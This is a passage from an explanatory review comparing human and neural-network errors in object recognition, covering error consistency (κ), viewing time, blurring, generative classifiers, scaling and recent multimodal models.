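Networks have more trouble than people when a photograph differs from their training images in ways that don't change what the object is. ObjectNet's backgrounds and viewpoints are the clearest example, but much smaller differences are enough. ImageNetV2 is a second test set, built by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. On a sample of 1,000 of its photographs, the five trained people were about as accurate as on ImageNet, while the networks lost 5 to 8 percentage points. The best network of 2020 was 89% accurate on ImageNetV2's objects, compared with more than 99% for the best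 person.

Misleading context also produces errors that seem peculiar to networks. ViT-3B labelled a hammer standing upright outdoors "shovel", and the ten most similar training images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. Vasudevan and colleagues attributed 13.8% of ViT-3B's real errors to such associations. In most of the others, the model confused similar things, such as two breeds of dog. They judged about 40% of the real errors to be "major", meaning that anyone who knew the categories would find the answer obviously wrong. They could see both the label and the model's answer when they judged, so the figure doesn't show how many people would have classified those photographs correctly.

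Newer networks get some of these photographs right. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong networks, including ViT-3B, had made major mistakes. A version of CoCa, a vision-language model from 2022 that they hadn't used to choose the photographs, got 42 of them right. The collection has the same bias as ImageNet-A because it consists of photographs that particular networks got wrong. Most of the older networks, from AlexNet to various ResNets, got 10 to 25 right. ViT-3B is far more accurate overall but got none right, because the researchers had started from its mistakes.

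The photographs that are hard for both people and networks are mostly of objects that are partly hidden, badly lit or unusual for their category. Some are also too small or unclear for people to agree on. People fail on the first group after a glance but recognise nearly all of them within ten seconds, so the errors that remain with more time are the network's alone. People keep disagreeing about the unclear pictures however long they look, and these are the most likely source of real shared errors.

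## How do viewing conditions and training change the gap?

In the standard experiment, people see each image for only 200 milliseconds, while the network processes every pixel without interruption. Extra time wouldn't help a feedforward network, because it performs the same fixed sequence of calculations on every image. Some of the errors that people and networks don't share may therefore come from the test conditions.

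### Performance and competence

In 2020, Chaz Firestone, one of the two psychologists who ran the adversarial-image experiments, distinguished performance from competence. Performance is how well a system does on a particular test, while competence is what it has the knowledge and ability to do. He argued that two systems with similar competence can still perform differently because of their "hardware", such as their memory capacity, as Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) explain in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. For example, someone who knows what a bird looks like may still miss one in a picture that vanishes too quickly.

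Funke and colleagues show how much a comparison can depend on the choice of images. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues had cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until most people no longer recognised the object. Recognition dropped sharply from one step to the next, and the size of that drop is called the "recognition gap". If 90% of people recognise the smallest recognisable crop but only 20% recognise the next one down, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer vision algorithms on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features that the algorithms lack.

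But Ullman and colleagues had used people's answers to find these crops. The two crops in each pair lay on either side of the point where people fail, and a machine would not necessarily fail at the same point. Funke and colleagues therefore repeated the search with BagNet-33, a network that classifies images from patches of 33 by 33 pixels. They cropped and shrank each photograph until the network's probability for the correct category fell below 0.5. On Ullman and colleagues' photographs, the network's average gap was 0.99.

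The network clearly has a sudden drop of its own, although the two gaps aren't on quite the same scale. One is a difference in the share of people, and the other is a difference in a single network's probability. Funke and colleagues point out that the smallest recognisable features still differ between people and networks, so the fairer test removed a difference in how abruptly they fail but not in which crops they fail on.

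Similar performance can be just as misleading. Funke and colleagues also tested people and a ResNet-50 on whether an image contained a closed outline. People were 88% accurate and the network 99.95%. The network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the width or colour of the lines, but people were still 91% accurate when the lines were white instead of black.

### How much longer viewing helps

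How much a brief exposure lowers people's accuracy depends on the task. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), online workers who saw an object for 100 milliseconds were about 92% as accurate as when they saw it for two seconds. Recognising activities took longer. The 54 online workers in *Can Deep Learning Recognize Subtle Human Activities?* (2020) chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. They were right on 72% to 80% of trials after 50 milliseconds, depending on the activity, and on more than 90% after 800 milliseconds.

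People need even longer for the smallest recognisable crops. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) found that recognition kept improving as exposure increased from 200 milliseconds to two seconds, and that masking reduced recognition most at 200 milliseconds. How well people recognised a crop at short exposures had a correlation of only 0.33 with how well they recognised it at long ones. Extra time may therefore change which images people fail on as well as how many. Some of the variation is probably noise, since the experiment seems to have had only ten observers, judging by its statistics.

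Klein (2024), in the talk *Error Consistency between Humans and Machines as a function of presentation duration*, described an experiment on how κ depends on viewing time. People saw natural, blurred and noisy images for 8.3 to 266 milliseconds before a mask and chose among eight categories. They did far better than chance after only 16.6 milliseconds (two monitor frames). Human–human consistency was already stable at that point, so people don't need a long look to share a pattern of easy and hard images. The talk's abstract gives no κ between people and networks, so it remains unclear whether very short exposures make human and network errors more alike.

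### Objects in unusual poses

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy and κ for people who saw images only briefly. They rendered 51 objects from 3D models, without backgrounds, in upright and rotated poses. Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds. After a flickering mask, participants chose between two names for the object. They later judged the same images again without a time limit, taking two seconds on average.

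The table compares them with five vision networks released between 2020 and 2022 and some vision-language models from 2023 and 2024. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| 12 people, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| 12 people, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| 5 vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
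| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

On the unusual poses, people were over 30 percentage points more accurate than the five vision networks when people had unlimited time, but only about three points more accurate when they had 40 milliseconds. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash already did almost as well on these poses as people who had unlimited time.

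The choice of images put the networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues had another network, EfficientNet, classify 180 rotations of each object, and 45 of the 96 rotated images they chose were ones it had misclassified. They also used EfficientNet's guesses as the wrong answer options, which similar networks are likely to choose. The five vision networks were right on 80.0% of the poses that EfficientNet had recognised, but on only 54.2% of those it had missed. EfficientNet misses only about 14.5% of random poses. If the test had kept that proportion, the five networks would have averaged roughly 76% correct.

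But selection can't explain the whole difference. Even on the poses EfficientNet had recognised, people with unlimited time were nearly perfect, while the best of the five networks scored 82%.

At 40 milliseconds, people and the five networks were about equally accurate on the unusual poses, so κ could have been as high as about 0.94 given their average accuracies. The similar accuracy avoids the main objection to the 2020 experiments, in which the networks were far less accurate than people. Ollikka and colleagues still found little consistency between people and networks, and significantly more among the networks. Each person saw an object in only one pose, so the researchers had to combine people into groups of three to cover all the images, which left only four composite observers.

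Guessing probably lowered κ too. With two options, people who don't recognise the object are still right half the time. An accuracy of 70% therefore suggests that people recognised about 40% of the objects and guessed on the other 60%. No network can predict the outcome of a guess. Guessing also makes people less consistent with one another, so human–human consistency is a better baseline here than network–network consistency. Ollikka and colleagues also describe people's errors as less predictable than those of the networks.

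Some of the errors suggest that people and networks used different features. All five networks labelled a rotated stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while people mostly recognised it even after seeing it for 40 milliseconds. Most people mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, but all the networks got it right. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely on an object's overall structure even in a brief glimpse, while networks rely on its details. This agrees with the earlier findings on texture, but a few examples picked after the experiment are weak evidence.

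It isn't clear why extra time helps people so much. It may let them gather more evidence, move their eyes across the object, or use feedback between visual areas. The gain between 40 and 150 milliseconds probably comes too early for eye movements. Feedback is plausible, but a similar argument for it has failed before. Researchers trained small feedforward networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and took the networks' failure as evidence that such tasks probably require feedback. Funke and colleagues then showed that ResNet-50, which also has no feedback, could learn the same tasks from 28,000 examples.

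### An image generator that classifies

Networks also differ in what they have learned to do. Most networks in this field are discriminative, meaning they learn to label images. A generative model learns what images look like and can produce new ones. Some theories of human vision also include a generative model, which the brain uses to work out what could have caused the light that reaches the eye. If these theories are right, generative networks might make more humanlike errors.

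Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested this with three systems that turn text into images. One of them, Google's Imagen, is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images with the help of a description. To classify a picture, the researchers add noise to it and have Imagen reconstruct it once for each category, with prompts such as "A bad photo of a dog". The category whose reconstruction is closest to the original is the answer. More precisely, they choose the category y with the smallest average, over many noise levels t, of

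w(t) × ‖x − x̂(t, y)‖²

Here x is the picture, x̂ is the reconstruction, and the weight w(t) makes low noise levels count more. The double bars measure the difference between the two pictures across all pixels.

Jaini and colleagues tested the generators on the 17 image sets of the model-vs-human benchmark. The table compares the generators with two networks that can't generate images, CLIP and ViT-22B (a vision transformer with 22 billion weights).

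| Model | Input width in pixels | Shape bias | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 64 | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 256 | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP | 224 | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 384 | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |

Imagen had the highest κ reported on the benchmark at the time, and a shape bias at least as strong as people's. Jaini and colleagues suggested that its generative training was a cause. They suspected that learning to remove noise makes a network rely less on fine texture.

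A ResNet-50 was trained on images with the same kind of noise to test this. With noise in the test images too, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its κ with people fell from 0.21 to 0.18 and its accuracy from 56% to 43%. With noise during training only, its shape bias was 57% and its κ was 0.24. Noise could therefore explain much of the shape bias, but not Imagen's lead in κ.

The other two generators both scored below CLIP, which is another reason to doubt that generative training explains κ. Imagen also differs from them in shrinking every picture to 64 by 64 pixels. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in resolution, size, training data and language components, so they couldn't attribute the results to any single factor.

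### Shrinking and blurring the input

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, argue that the shrinking explains Imagen's result. Shrinking acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps coarse structure and removes fine detail. A pair of stripes, one light and one dark, needs at least two pixels, so a picture 64 pixels wide can show at most 32 pairs.

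They tested this idea with OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an open version of CLIP trained on about two billion images with text. Without retraining the network, they either blurred each test image or shrank it to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again. Their best blur had a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, about 1% of the image's width. This blur leaves about half the contrast of a pattern with 17 pairs of stripes across the image, and less than a tenth of the contrast of one with 32 pairs.

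| | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken images | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 95% | 73% |
| People with one another | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |

Shrinking the images was enough to raise OpenCLIP's κ above Imagen's 0.31, and blurring them raised it further. Most of the other networks also became more consistent with people when Wolff and colleagues blurred the images, until the blur became too strong. The learned filter, a set of adjustments to coarse and fine detail optimised by computer for the highest κ, also mainly kept the coarse detail. Its κ of 0.38 is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same images to fit and test the filter.

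The experiment shows that a network can get a higher κ than Imagen without generative training. It doesn't quite prove that shrinking the images caused Imagen's high κ, since that would require changing the resolution in Imagen itself. But Imagen's high κ needs no special explanation if an ordinary network gets a higher one with images of the same size.

Shrinking the inputs explains Imagen's shape bias less well. Stable Diffusion had a shape bias of 93% with 512-pixel inputs, and Parti had one of 92% with 256-pixel inputs, so both almost matched Imagen without such drastic shrinking. Generative training could still contribute to their high shape bias, although the models also differ in other ways.

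### Contrast sensitivity in a short glimpse

Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because people don't take in all the fine detail of an image in 200 milliseconds either. Vision scientists measure how well people see detail by showing them striped patterns and reducing the contrast until they can only just see the stripes. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by this lowest visible contrast, so someone who needs a contrast of 1% has a sensitivity of 100.

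The contrast sensitivity function describes how sensitivity to a striped pattern depends on the width of the stripes and on how quickly the pattern changes. People are most sensitive to stripes of medium width when they have plenty of time, but to wider stripes when the pattern changes quickly, as it does in a short flash. A short exposure therefore acts roughly like a low-pass filter.

Wolff and colleagues calculated the contrast sensitivity function for a 200-millisecond flash using a model that D. H. Kelly published in 1979. A sudden flash contains many rates of change at once, so they combined the model's predictions for all of them. They also accounted for the size of the benchmark's images, which covered three degrees of the observer's visual field. They then looked for the blur that best matched the result, giving more weight to coarse patterns because these contain most of the contrast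 in natural images. It was about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that had given the highest κ. When they used the function as the filter instead, κ was 0.365, practically the same as with the best blur.

This is good evidence for their account, because Kelly's model was based on people's sensitivity to stripes, not on their errors on the benchmark. But Kelly measured the faintest moving or flickering stripes people could see, and most benchmark pictures have much stronger contrast, so the model may overstate how much detail people lose.

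Testing other exposure times would help to settle whether this account is right. If it is, the best blur should be stronger when people see the images for 40 milliseconds, and weaker when they see them for longer. Wolff and colleagues didn't test longer exposures because they expected people to make too few errors for a useful κ, and many of those errors to come from lapses of attention or slips of the hand. People would also move their eyes around the image, which could change their errors for other reasons.

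### The highest κ at each level of accuracy

Wolff and colleagues also calculated the highest κ that a model could reach on the benchmark at each level of accuracy. They call the resulting curve a frontier, because no model can be above it. They started by rewriting κ between a model and one person as

κ = 2(r − pq) / (p + q − 2pq)

p is the model's accuracy, q is the person's, and r is the share of images that both get right. For a given model accuracy, the denominator is fixed, so κ depends only on which images the model gets right. If a model is right on 70 of 100 images and all the people are equally accurate, κ is highest when those are the 70 images that the most people recognised. When people's accuracies differ, the calculation gives their responses different weights.

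The researchers tried every possible number of correct answers in each condition and averaged the results as the benchmark does. The highest possible κ was 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. Above that accuracy, the maximum κ falls, reaching zero at perfect accuracy because the model makes no errors that it could share with humans.

No real model is likely to reach 0.674. The calculation uses people's actual responses, including their slips and lucky guesses, and most distortions were tested on only four people. A model that receives only the images can't predict that two of the four happened to miss an easy image. Still, the frontier shows that above 67% accuracy, the highest κ a model can reach falls as its accuracy rises.

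The frontier also suggests a simpler explanation, that blurring might raise κ by bringing a model's accuracy closer to people's. Blurring reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, exactly the human average. Wolff and colleagues found that OpenCLIP models tended to have their highest κ when they were about as accurate as people.

Matching people's accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole increase in κ. Before blurring, the average accuracies allowed a κ of up to about 0.84, but the actual value was 0.28. Under the copying model of Klein and colleagues, the share of human outcomes that the network copies rises from about 26% to 37%, so the overlap seems to have grown. These calculations are rough because the averages hide much larger differences in accuracy for some distortions. The kind of detail removed clearly matters too. When Wolff and colleagues removed coarse structure and kept fine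 detail, accuracy fell sharply and κ was low.

### Mixing the two kinds of training

Imagen and CLIP differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of generative training. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) therefore varied the training while keeping the network design and the data the same. They used joint energy-based models, in which a single network both classifies and generates images. Like any classifier, the network gives each category a score. The differences between the scores determine the label, while their overall level indicates how much the input resembles the training images.

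A number called α sets the balance between the two tasks:

training goal = (1 − α) × labelling images + α × modelling images

At α = 0 the network learns only to label images, and at α = 1 it learns only what images look like. The researchers rescaled the second objective so that both have a similar influence on training. They trained eleven networks on ImageNet, with α going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

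On the model-vs-human benchmark, the network's κ with people was highest when the two tasks had roughly equal weight, at an α of about 0.5 to 0.6. The best α differed for other comparisons. On CIFAR-10H, a set of tiny pictures with about 51 human answers each, the network at α = 0.8 came closest to the spread of people's answers.

The purely generative network (α = 1) never learned which category belongs to which score, so its labels are essentially random and its low κ is not evidence against generative learning. The comparison with α = 0 is more informative because that network did learn to label images. Adding some generative training made its errors more like people's.

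This result is compatible with the blurring experiment. Wolff and colleagues showed that a network can do better than Imagen without generative training, while Chang Ortega and colleagues showed that generative training can help when all else is equal. The effect Chang Ortega and colleagues found is too small to explain Imagen's lead, since even their best mixed networks had a lower κ than Stable Diffusion's 0.26.

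They go further and write that humanlike vision "appears to require both" kinds of learning. The blurred OpenCLIP is evidence against this, at least for κ, because it had no generative training and still had a much higher κ than any of the mixed networks. It also learned from far more data, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of training is better, but it does show that a high κ doesn't require generative training.

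Both effects may have the same cause. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that generative training makes a network rely more on overall shape and less on local texture, as blurring does. If so, blurring the test images should help the purely discriminative network more than the mixed ones, shrinking the difference between them. Neither group has tested this.

The two papers also use different values for human–human consistency on the benchmark. Chang Ortega and colleagues give about 0.39, while Wolff and colleagues give 0.43. Depending on which value is right, the blurred OpenCLIP's κ of 0.37 is either about 0.02 or 0.06 below the human level.

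### The same network with different errors

Blurring the test images raised OpenCLIP's κ by 0.09 without changing any of its weights. A higher κ therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned to process images more like people do.

In Firestone's terms, the network may already have had the competence to recognise objects from their coarse structure, and the sharp images kept it from showing this. But the blur may just hide the texture the network would otherwise use. The rise in shape bias from 60% to 96% is consistent with both explanations. A network that normally relies on texture has to use shape when the texture isn't visible, and it will go back to texture when given a sharp image.

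In ordinary use, networks usually receive sharp images, so they will still make errors that people wouldn't. Blurring these images too would make the errors more humanlike, but on the benchmark, blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by six percentage points. When Jang and Tong trained convolutional networks on blurred images in 2024, κ rose only slightly and stayed below 0.2. Wolff and colleagues suggest that networks trained this way learn to handle blur, so a blurred image no longer leads them to make the same errors as people.

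## Do errors become more human as models grow?

Errors become more human up to a point. While networks are less accurate than people, their errors usually become more like people's as their accuracy improves. Once networks are more accurate than people, κ tends to level off, and some researchers find that networks become less like people in how they use the image.

"Growth" can mean several things. A model can have more parameters, which are the weights adjusted during training. It can learn from more images, or from text as well as images. It can also become more accurate, though researchers can only raise accuracy indirectly, through changes like these. These changes often happen together. ViT-22B, for example, has 22 billion parameters and learned from about four billion images, while ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and usually learns from 1.3 million images. If ViT-22B makes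 more humanlike errors than ResNet-50, we can't tell from this comparison whether its size or its training data is responsible.

### More parameters or more data?

To separate the two, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 networks from scratch for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. They varied the width of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, from one-sixteenth to four times the original. They trained these versions and many other designs on datasets ranging from one image per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, a similar collection of 1.5 million photographs.

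They measured two kinds of similarity. For behaviour, they compared each network's confusions on 240 images with the pooled human responses from the object experiments of Rajalingham and colleagues. For the brain, they tested how well each network's internal activity predicted recordings from four visual areas in primates. Both scores have a maximum of 1. The curves that best fitted the results were

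behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. As C grows, the last term in each formula shrinks towards zero, so the behavioural score approaches 1 but the neural score never exceeds 0.48.

The behavioural score approaches 1 slowly. Ten times as much computation removes about 13% of the remaining difference from people, and halving the difference takes roughly 100,000 times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

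Adding data helped more than adding parameters. They estimate that someone with ten times the computation should use about five times as much data and only double the number of parameters to get the best overall score, which averages behaviour and the four brain areas. The type of data mattered too. Networks trained on photographs of places scored lower than the curves predicted, and training on handwritten digits barely helped. Differences between designs mostly faded with enough training. CORnet-S, the recurrent network modelled on the brain, had an early advantage that shrank as the training set grew.

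This is the clearest evidence that growth itself makes networks' confusions more human, because the researchers controlled what changed. But their measure describes people as a group, so it can't show whether a network fails on the same trials as any one person. The behavioural score also closely followed accuracy on the training task, so the networks' confusions may have become more human mainly because the networks were getting better at recognising objects.

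### A network with 22 billion parameters

Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, tested a much larger network, ViT-22B, on the model-vs-human benchmark, with its 90 observers. They fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on ImageNet, with images 224, 384 or 560 pixels wide. The 384-pixel version had a shape bias of 87%, the highest recorded for a network at the time, when most scored 20–30%. The 560-pixel version had the highest κ with people of all the models compared.

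This result fits the 2021 finding that larger training sets often go with a higher κ. But the record depends on which version of ViT-22B is tested. Jaini and colleagues later reported a κ of 0.26 for the 384-pixel version, slightly below CLIP's 0.28, although CLIP was trained on only a tenth as many images. Blurring the test images can also raise κ without any growth in the model. ViT-22B also differed from the other models in its training data and method, so its high scores can't be credited to its 22 billion parameters alone.

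Larger networks have stopped making many of the errors that once seemed unlike human ones. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, a small vision transformer trained on a large collection of images classified 31% correctly, and ViT-22B classified 84% correctly. When Dehghani and colleagues matched ViT-22B's image features with text, its accuracy rose to 90%, about the same as the estimate for people. Networks and people could now be failing on the same set of photographs in ImageNet-A, which was impossible when networks failed on nearly all of them, but similar accuracy doesn't show that they are.

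Although ViT-22B was unusually humanlike in its shape bias and its errors, its internal measure of how similar two images look was an unusually poor match for people's judgements. Dehghani and colleagues compared the two after adapting the network to images 64 pixels wide. It scored 64.9, lower than all the other models in the comparison and barely above the 62.3 that the same network scored before any training.

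### Which parts of the image do people and networks use?

The strongest case against convergence comes from research on which parts of an image are useful for recognising the object in it. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used maps from two online games. In both, a player uncovers the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for recognising the object, and a partner tries to name it as quickly as possible. The partner is another person in Clicktionary, which covers 200 images, and a neural network in ClickMe, which covers 196,499. Averaging the players' choices gives a map of the regions that people consider important.

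For each network, the researchers calculated how much a small change to each pixel would change the output. They correlated the resulting map with the human map for each image and divided the result by the agreement between groups of people, which was 0.66. A network that agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other would score 100%.

Of the 84 networks, DenseNet-121 agreed most with humans on ClickMe, scoring 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet-121, higher accuracy went with lower agreement. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8% on ImageNet, scored only 22% on ClickMe. BagNet-33, which sees only small patches of an image and was 63% accurate, also scored 22%.

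People tend to mark the centre of a photograph because the object is usually there. As a control, Fel and colleagues compared each human map with the average of all human maps, which contains no information about the particular image. Only half of the 84 networks scored higher than this average did.

Both kinds of map have weaknesses. A network's map shows how sensitive it is to tiny changes, not exactly which parts it needs to recognise the object. The human maps show what players chose to reveal to a partner, which may differ from what they use themselves. But the human maps aren't arbitrary, because *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023) reports that people classified images more accurately at a glance when they relied on these regions than when they relied on the most eye-catching ones. Players mostly marked the faces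 of animals and the wheels and headlights of cars. For a photograph of a hare, they marked the head, while a vision transformer relied partly on the grass.

Fel and colleagues also tested how people used these regions. They gave 199 online participants 550 milliseconds to decide whether a photograph showed an animal, with between 1% and 100% of its important pixels visible. They report that more accurate networks matched people less well both in this experiment and on the maps from both games.

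The trade-off isn't inevitable, however. Fel and colleagues trained some networks to use the same regions as people by adding a term to the usual training goal:

training goal = labelling error + λ × difference between the network's map and the human map

The number λ sets how much the maps matter. The researchers compared the maps at several levels of detail, so a network could learn the rough location of the important region as well as its exact shape. They also rescaled both maps and ignored everything below average, so only the most important regions counted. This method, called the neural harmonizer, made networks such as VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer more accurate and more similar to people.

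These networks unsurprisingly matched ClickMe maps better, because they had learned from other ClickMe maps. Their improvement on Clicktionary is more convincing because Clicktionary used different images and a human partner. Neither comparison of maps shows whether the networks' errors also became more human.

Linsley and Serre take the success of this training as evidence that the problem lies in networks' training data and objectives rather than in their design. They describe the mismatch with human vision as "pervasive and worsening". In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Linsley, Feng and Serre extend the claim to three benchmarks. They report that networks' similarity to primates once improved with accuracy, but has levelled off or fallen as networks matched or exceeded human accuracy. They argue that vision scientists should develop their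 own models based on biological vision instead of waiting for better AI to provide them.

The later decline and the rising behavioural curve of Gokce and Schrimpf mostly cover different stages, so they conflict less than they seem to. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted their curves to networks trained on up to about 1.5 million images, while the decline appears in networks at or above human accuracy. Both groups found that improvement on neural responses had stalled.

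Networks also gain some abilities in a different order from people. *The 3D-PC* (Linsley, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used realistic scenes containing a green camera and a red ball, and asked which was closer or whether the camera could "see" the ball. Ten people judged distance with 75% accuracy, and another 20 judged the camera's view with 87%. Several of the 327 networks matched people on distance, and networks that did better on ImageNet tended to do better on this task. But on the camera's view, which people found easier, no network scored above 54% without further training on the task (guessing would give 50%). GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3 did no better. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that progress on one visual task need not bring networks closer to the human pattern on another.

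### New distortions for web-scale models

Models trained on web images have often already seen the distortions that researchers use to test them. *LAION-C* shows that noisy and blurred pictures like those in older tests are easy to find in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images. A model that recognises such pictures may do so only because it was trained on similar ones. *LAION-C* therefore introduces six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding photographs from small tiles of other photographs or covering them with hundreds of geometric shapes.

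The study tested 58 models and 19 people. The people saw each image for 2.5 seconds, much longer than the usual 200 milliseconds. The table gives accuracies averaged over five strengths of each distortion.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other photographs | 51% | 58% | 54% |
| Shifted strips and colours | 71% | 79% | 78% |
| Vertical lines | 44% | 55% | 58% |
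| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53% | 63% | 99% |
| Geometric shapes | 34% | 40% | 81% |
| Stickers | 29% | 36% | 53% |
| Average of all six | 47% | 55% | 68% |

Choosing the best of many models for each distortion slightly overstates the models' accuracy. But EVA-G, the best model overall, was also about as accurate as the average person on the mosaics and shifted strips, and more accurate on the other four distortions. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, multimodal models from 2024, averaged 54% and 50%. ResNet-50 averaged 20%, so networks went from far less accurate than people to more accurate.

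They probably did this partly by using information that people don't. At the highest strength, the stickers covered about 92% of the object, and *LAION-C* suggests that models recognised some of these pictures from what was left of the background. Training a vision transformer on the same distortions raised its accuracy on stickers from 25% to 67%, so the pictures contained a lot of information that people missed.

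The paper concludes that better models have not become more human, because κ between models and people covered about the same range as in 2021. It gives that range as 0.15 to 0.45 in one place and 0 to 0.4 in another. The similarity to the 2021 range is weak evidence either way, because the images, distortions and viewing times differ from those used then. Only one person saw each image, so the paper has no measure of human–human consistency to compare the models with.

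The way κ was calculated may also matter. The 2021 benchmark calculated κ at each distortion strength and averaged the results. *LAION-C* describes comparing each model with a single list of all human responses. If that list combines easy and hard strengths, κ can be high even when people and models fail on different images. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 90% of the weakly distorted images and 10% of the strongly distorted ones, but otherwise fail independently. κ is zero within each strength and 0.64 when the two are combined.

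### The multimodal models of 2026

Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models, including much newer ones such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 80 silhouettes. Error consistency among the ten human observers was 0.489.

More accurate models tended to have a higher κ, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.38, and seems to come mostly from the weaker models. In the paper's per-model results, the 11 models that were less accurate than people had an average κ of 0.28, while the other 34 averaged 0.40. Among those 34, the 15 most accurate averaged 0.40 and the remaining 19 averaged 0.41, so κ levelled off once models reached roughly human accuracy.

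Some companies and research groups release the same generation of model in several sizes, which allows a rough test of the effect of size. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts, so the order of their models in the table follows how the companies market them.

| Models, from smallest to largest | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 | 70%, 79%, 79% | 0.29, 0.40, 0.47 |
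| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 82%, 84%, 84% | 0.32, 0.34, 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 81%, 82% | 0.45, 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | 75%, 69%, 83% | 0.43, 0.44, 0.43 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B, 7B | 77%, 82% | 0.33, 0.39 |
| SmolVLM 256M, 2B | 43%, 72% | 0.25, 0.30 |

The largest model had a higher κ than the smallest in all six groups, although the difference for Claude was negligible. With only 80 images, each difference is weak evidence on its own, but together they suggest that larger models of the same generation make slightly more humanlike errors. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini were equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain the difference in κ between them.

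Newer generations don't show the same pattern. κ rose slightly from 0.47 for GPT-5 to 0.51 for GPT-5.5. For Claude Opus versions 4.5 to 4.8, it was 0.43, 0.59, 0.33 and 0.39, and for Claude Sonnet it fell from 0.47 in version 4.6 to 0.32 in version 5. Much of this could be noise, but these results don't support the idea that each new release makes more humanlike errors than the last.

Adding language had no consistent effect either. κ ranged from 0.22 to 0.45 for the four image encoders trained with text, and from 0.17 to 0.44 for the five trained on unlabeled images alone. CLIP had the highest κ of the encoders trained with text, but DINOv2, which learned without text, almost matched it. Athreya and Malladi used another 80 silhouettes to turn the internal activity of all these encoders into answers, which was help the multimodal models didn't get.

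Language made more difference when people and models chose which of three objects was least like the other two. This task has no correct answer, so models were scored on how often they agreed with the most common human choice. CLIP agreed on 50% of the trials, more than any other encoder. LLaVA-1.5, which combines a version of CLIP with a language model, agreed on only 32%, less than the 39% it would have scored by always choosing the first object. The format may have lowered its score, because LLaVA-1.5 received the three objects in one numbered picture, while CLIP received them separately. GPT-5.5 received the same format as LLaVA-1.5 and agreed on 56%, the highest of any model but still well below the roughly 86% of the time that people make the most common choice.

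### How much does κ fall because models overtake people?

A simple calculation shows how much a model's κ falls solely because it becomes more accurate than people, if it still finds the same images hard. Suppose each image has a difficulty for people and a difficulty for the model, both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.72. People and the model each fail on every image above a certain difficulty. People are right on 72% of the images, as they were on the silhouettes. The calculation varies the model's accuracy and keeps the difficulty of every image fixed.

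| Model's accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 72% | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.46 |
| 85% | 0.41 |
| 95% | 0.20 |

κ rises until the model is as accurate as people and then falls, even though the model never becomes more or less human in what it finds difficult. A researcher who tested a series of improving models could mistake this for convergence followed by divergence.

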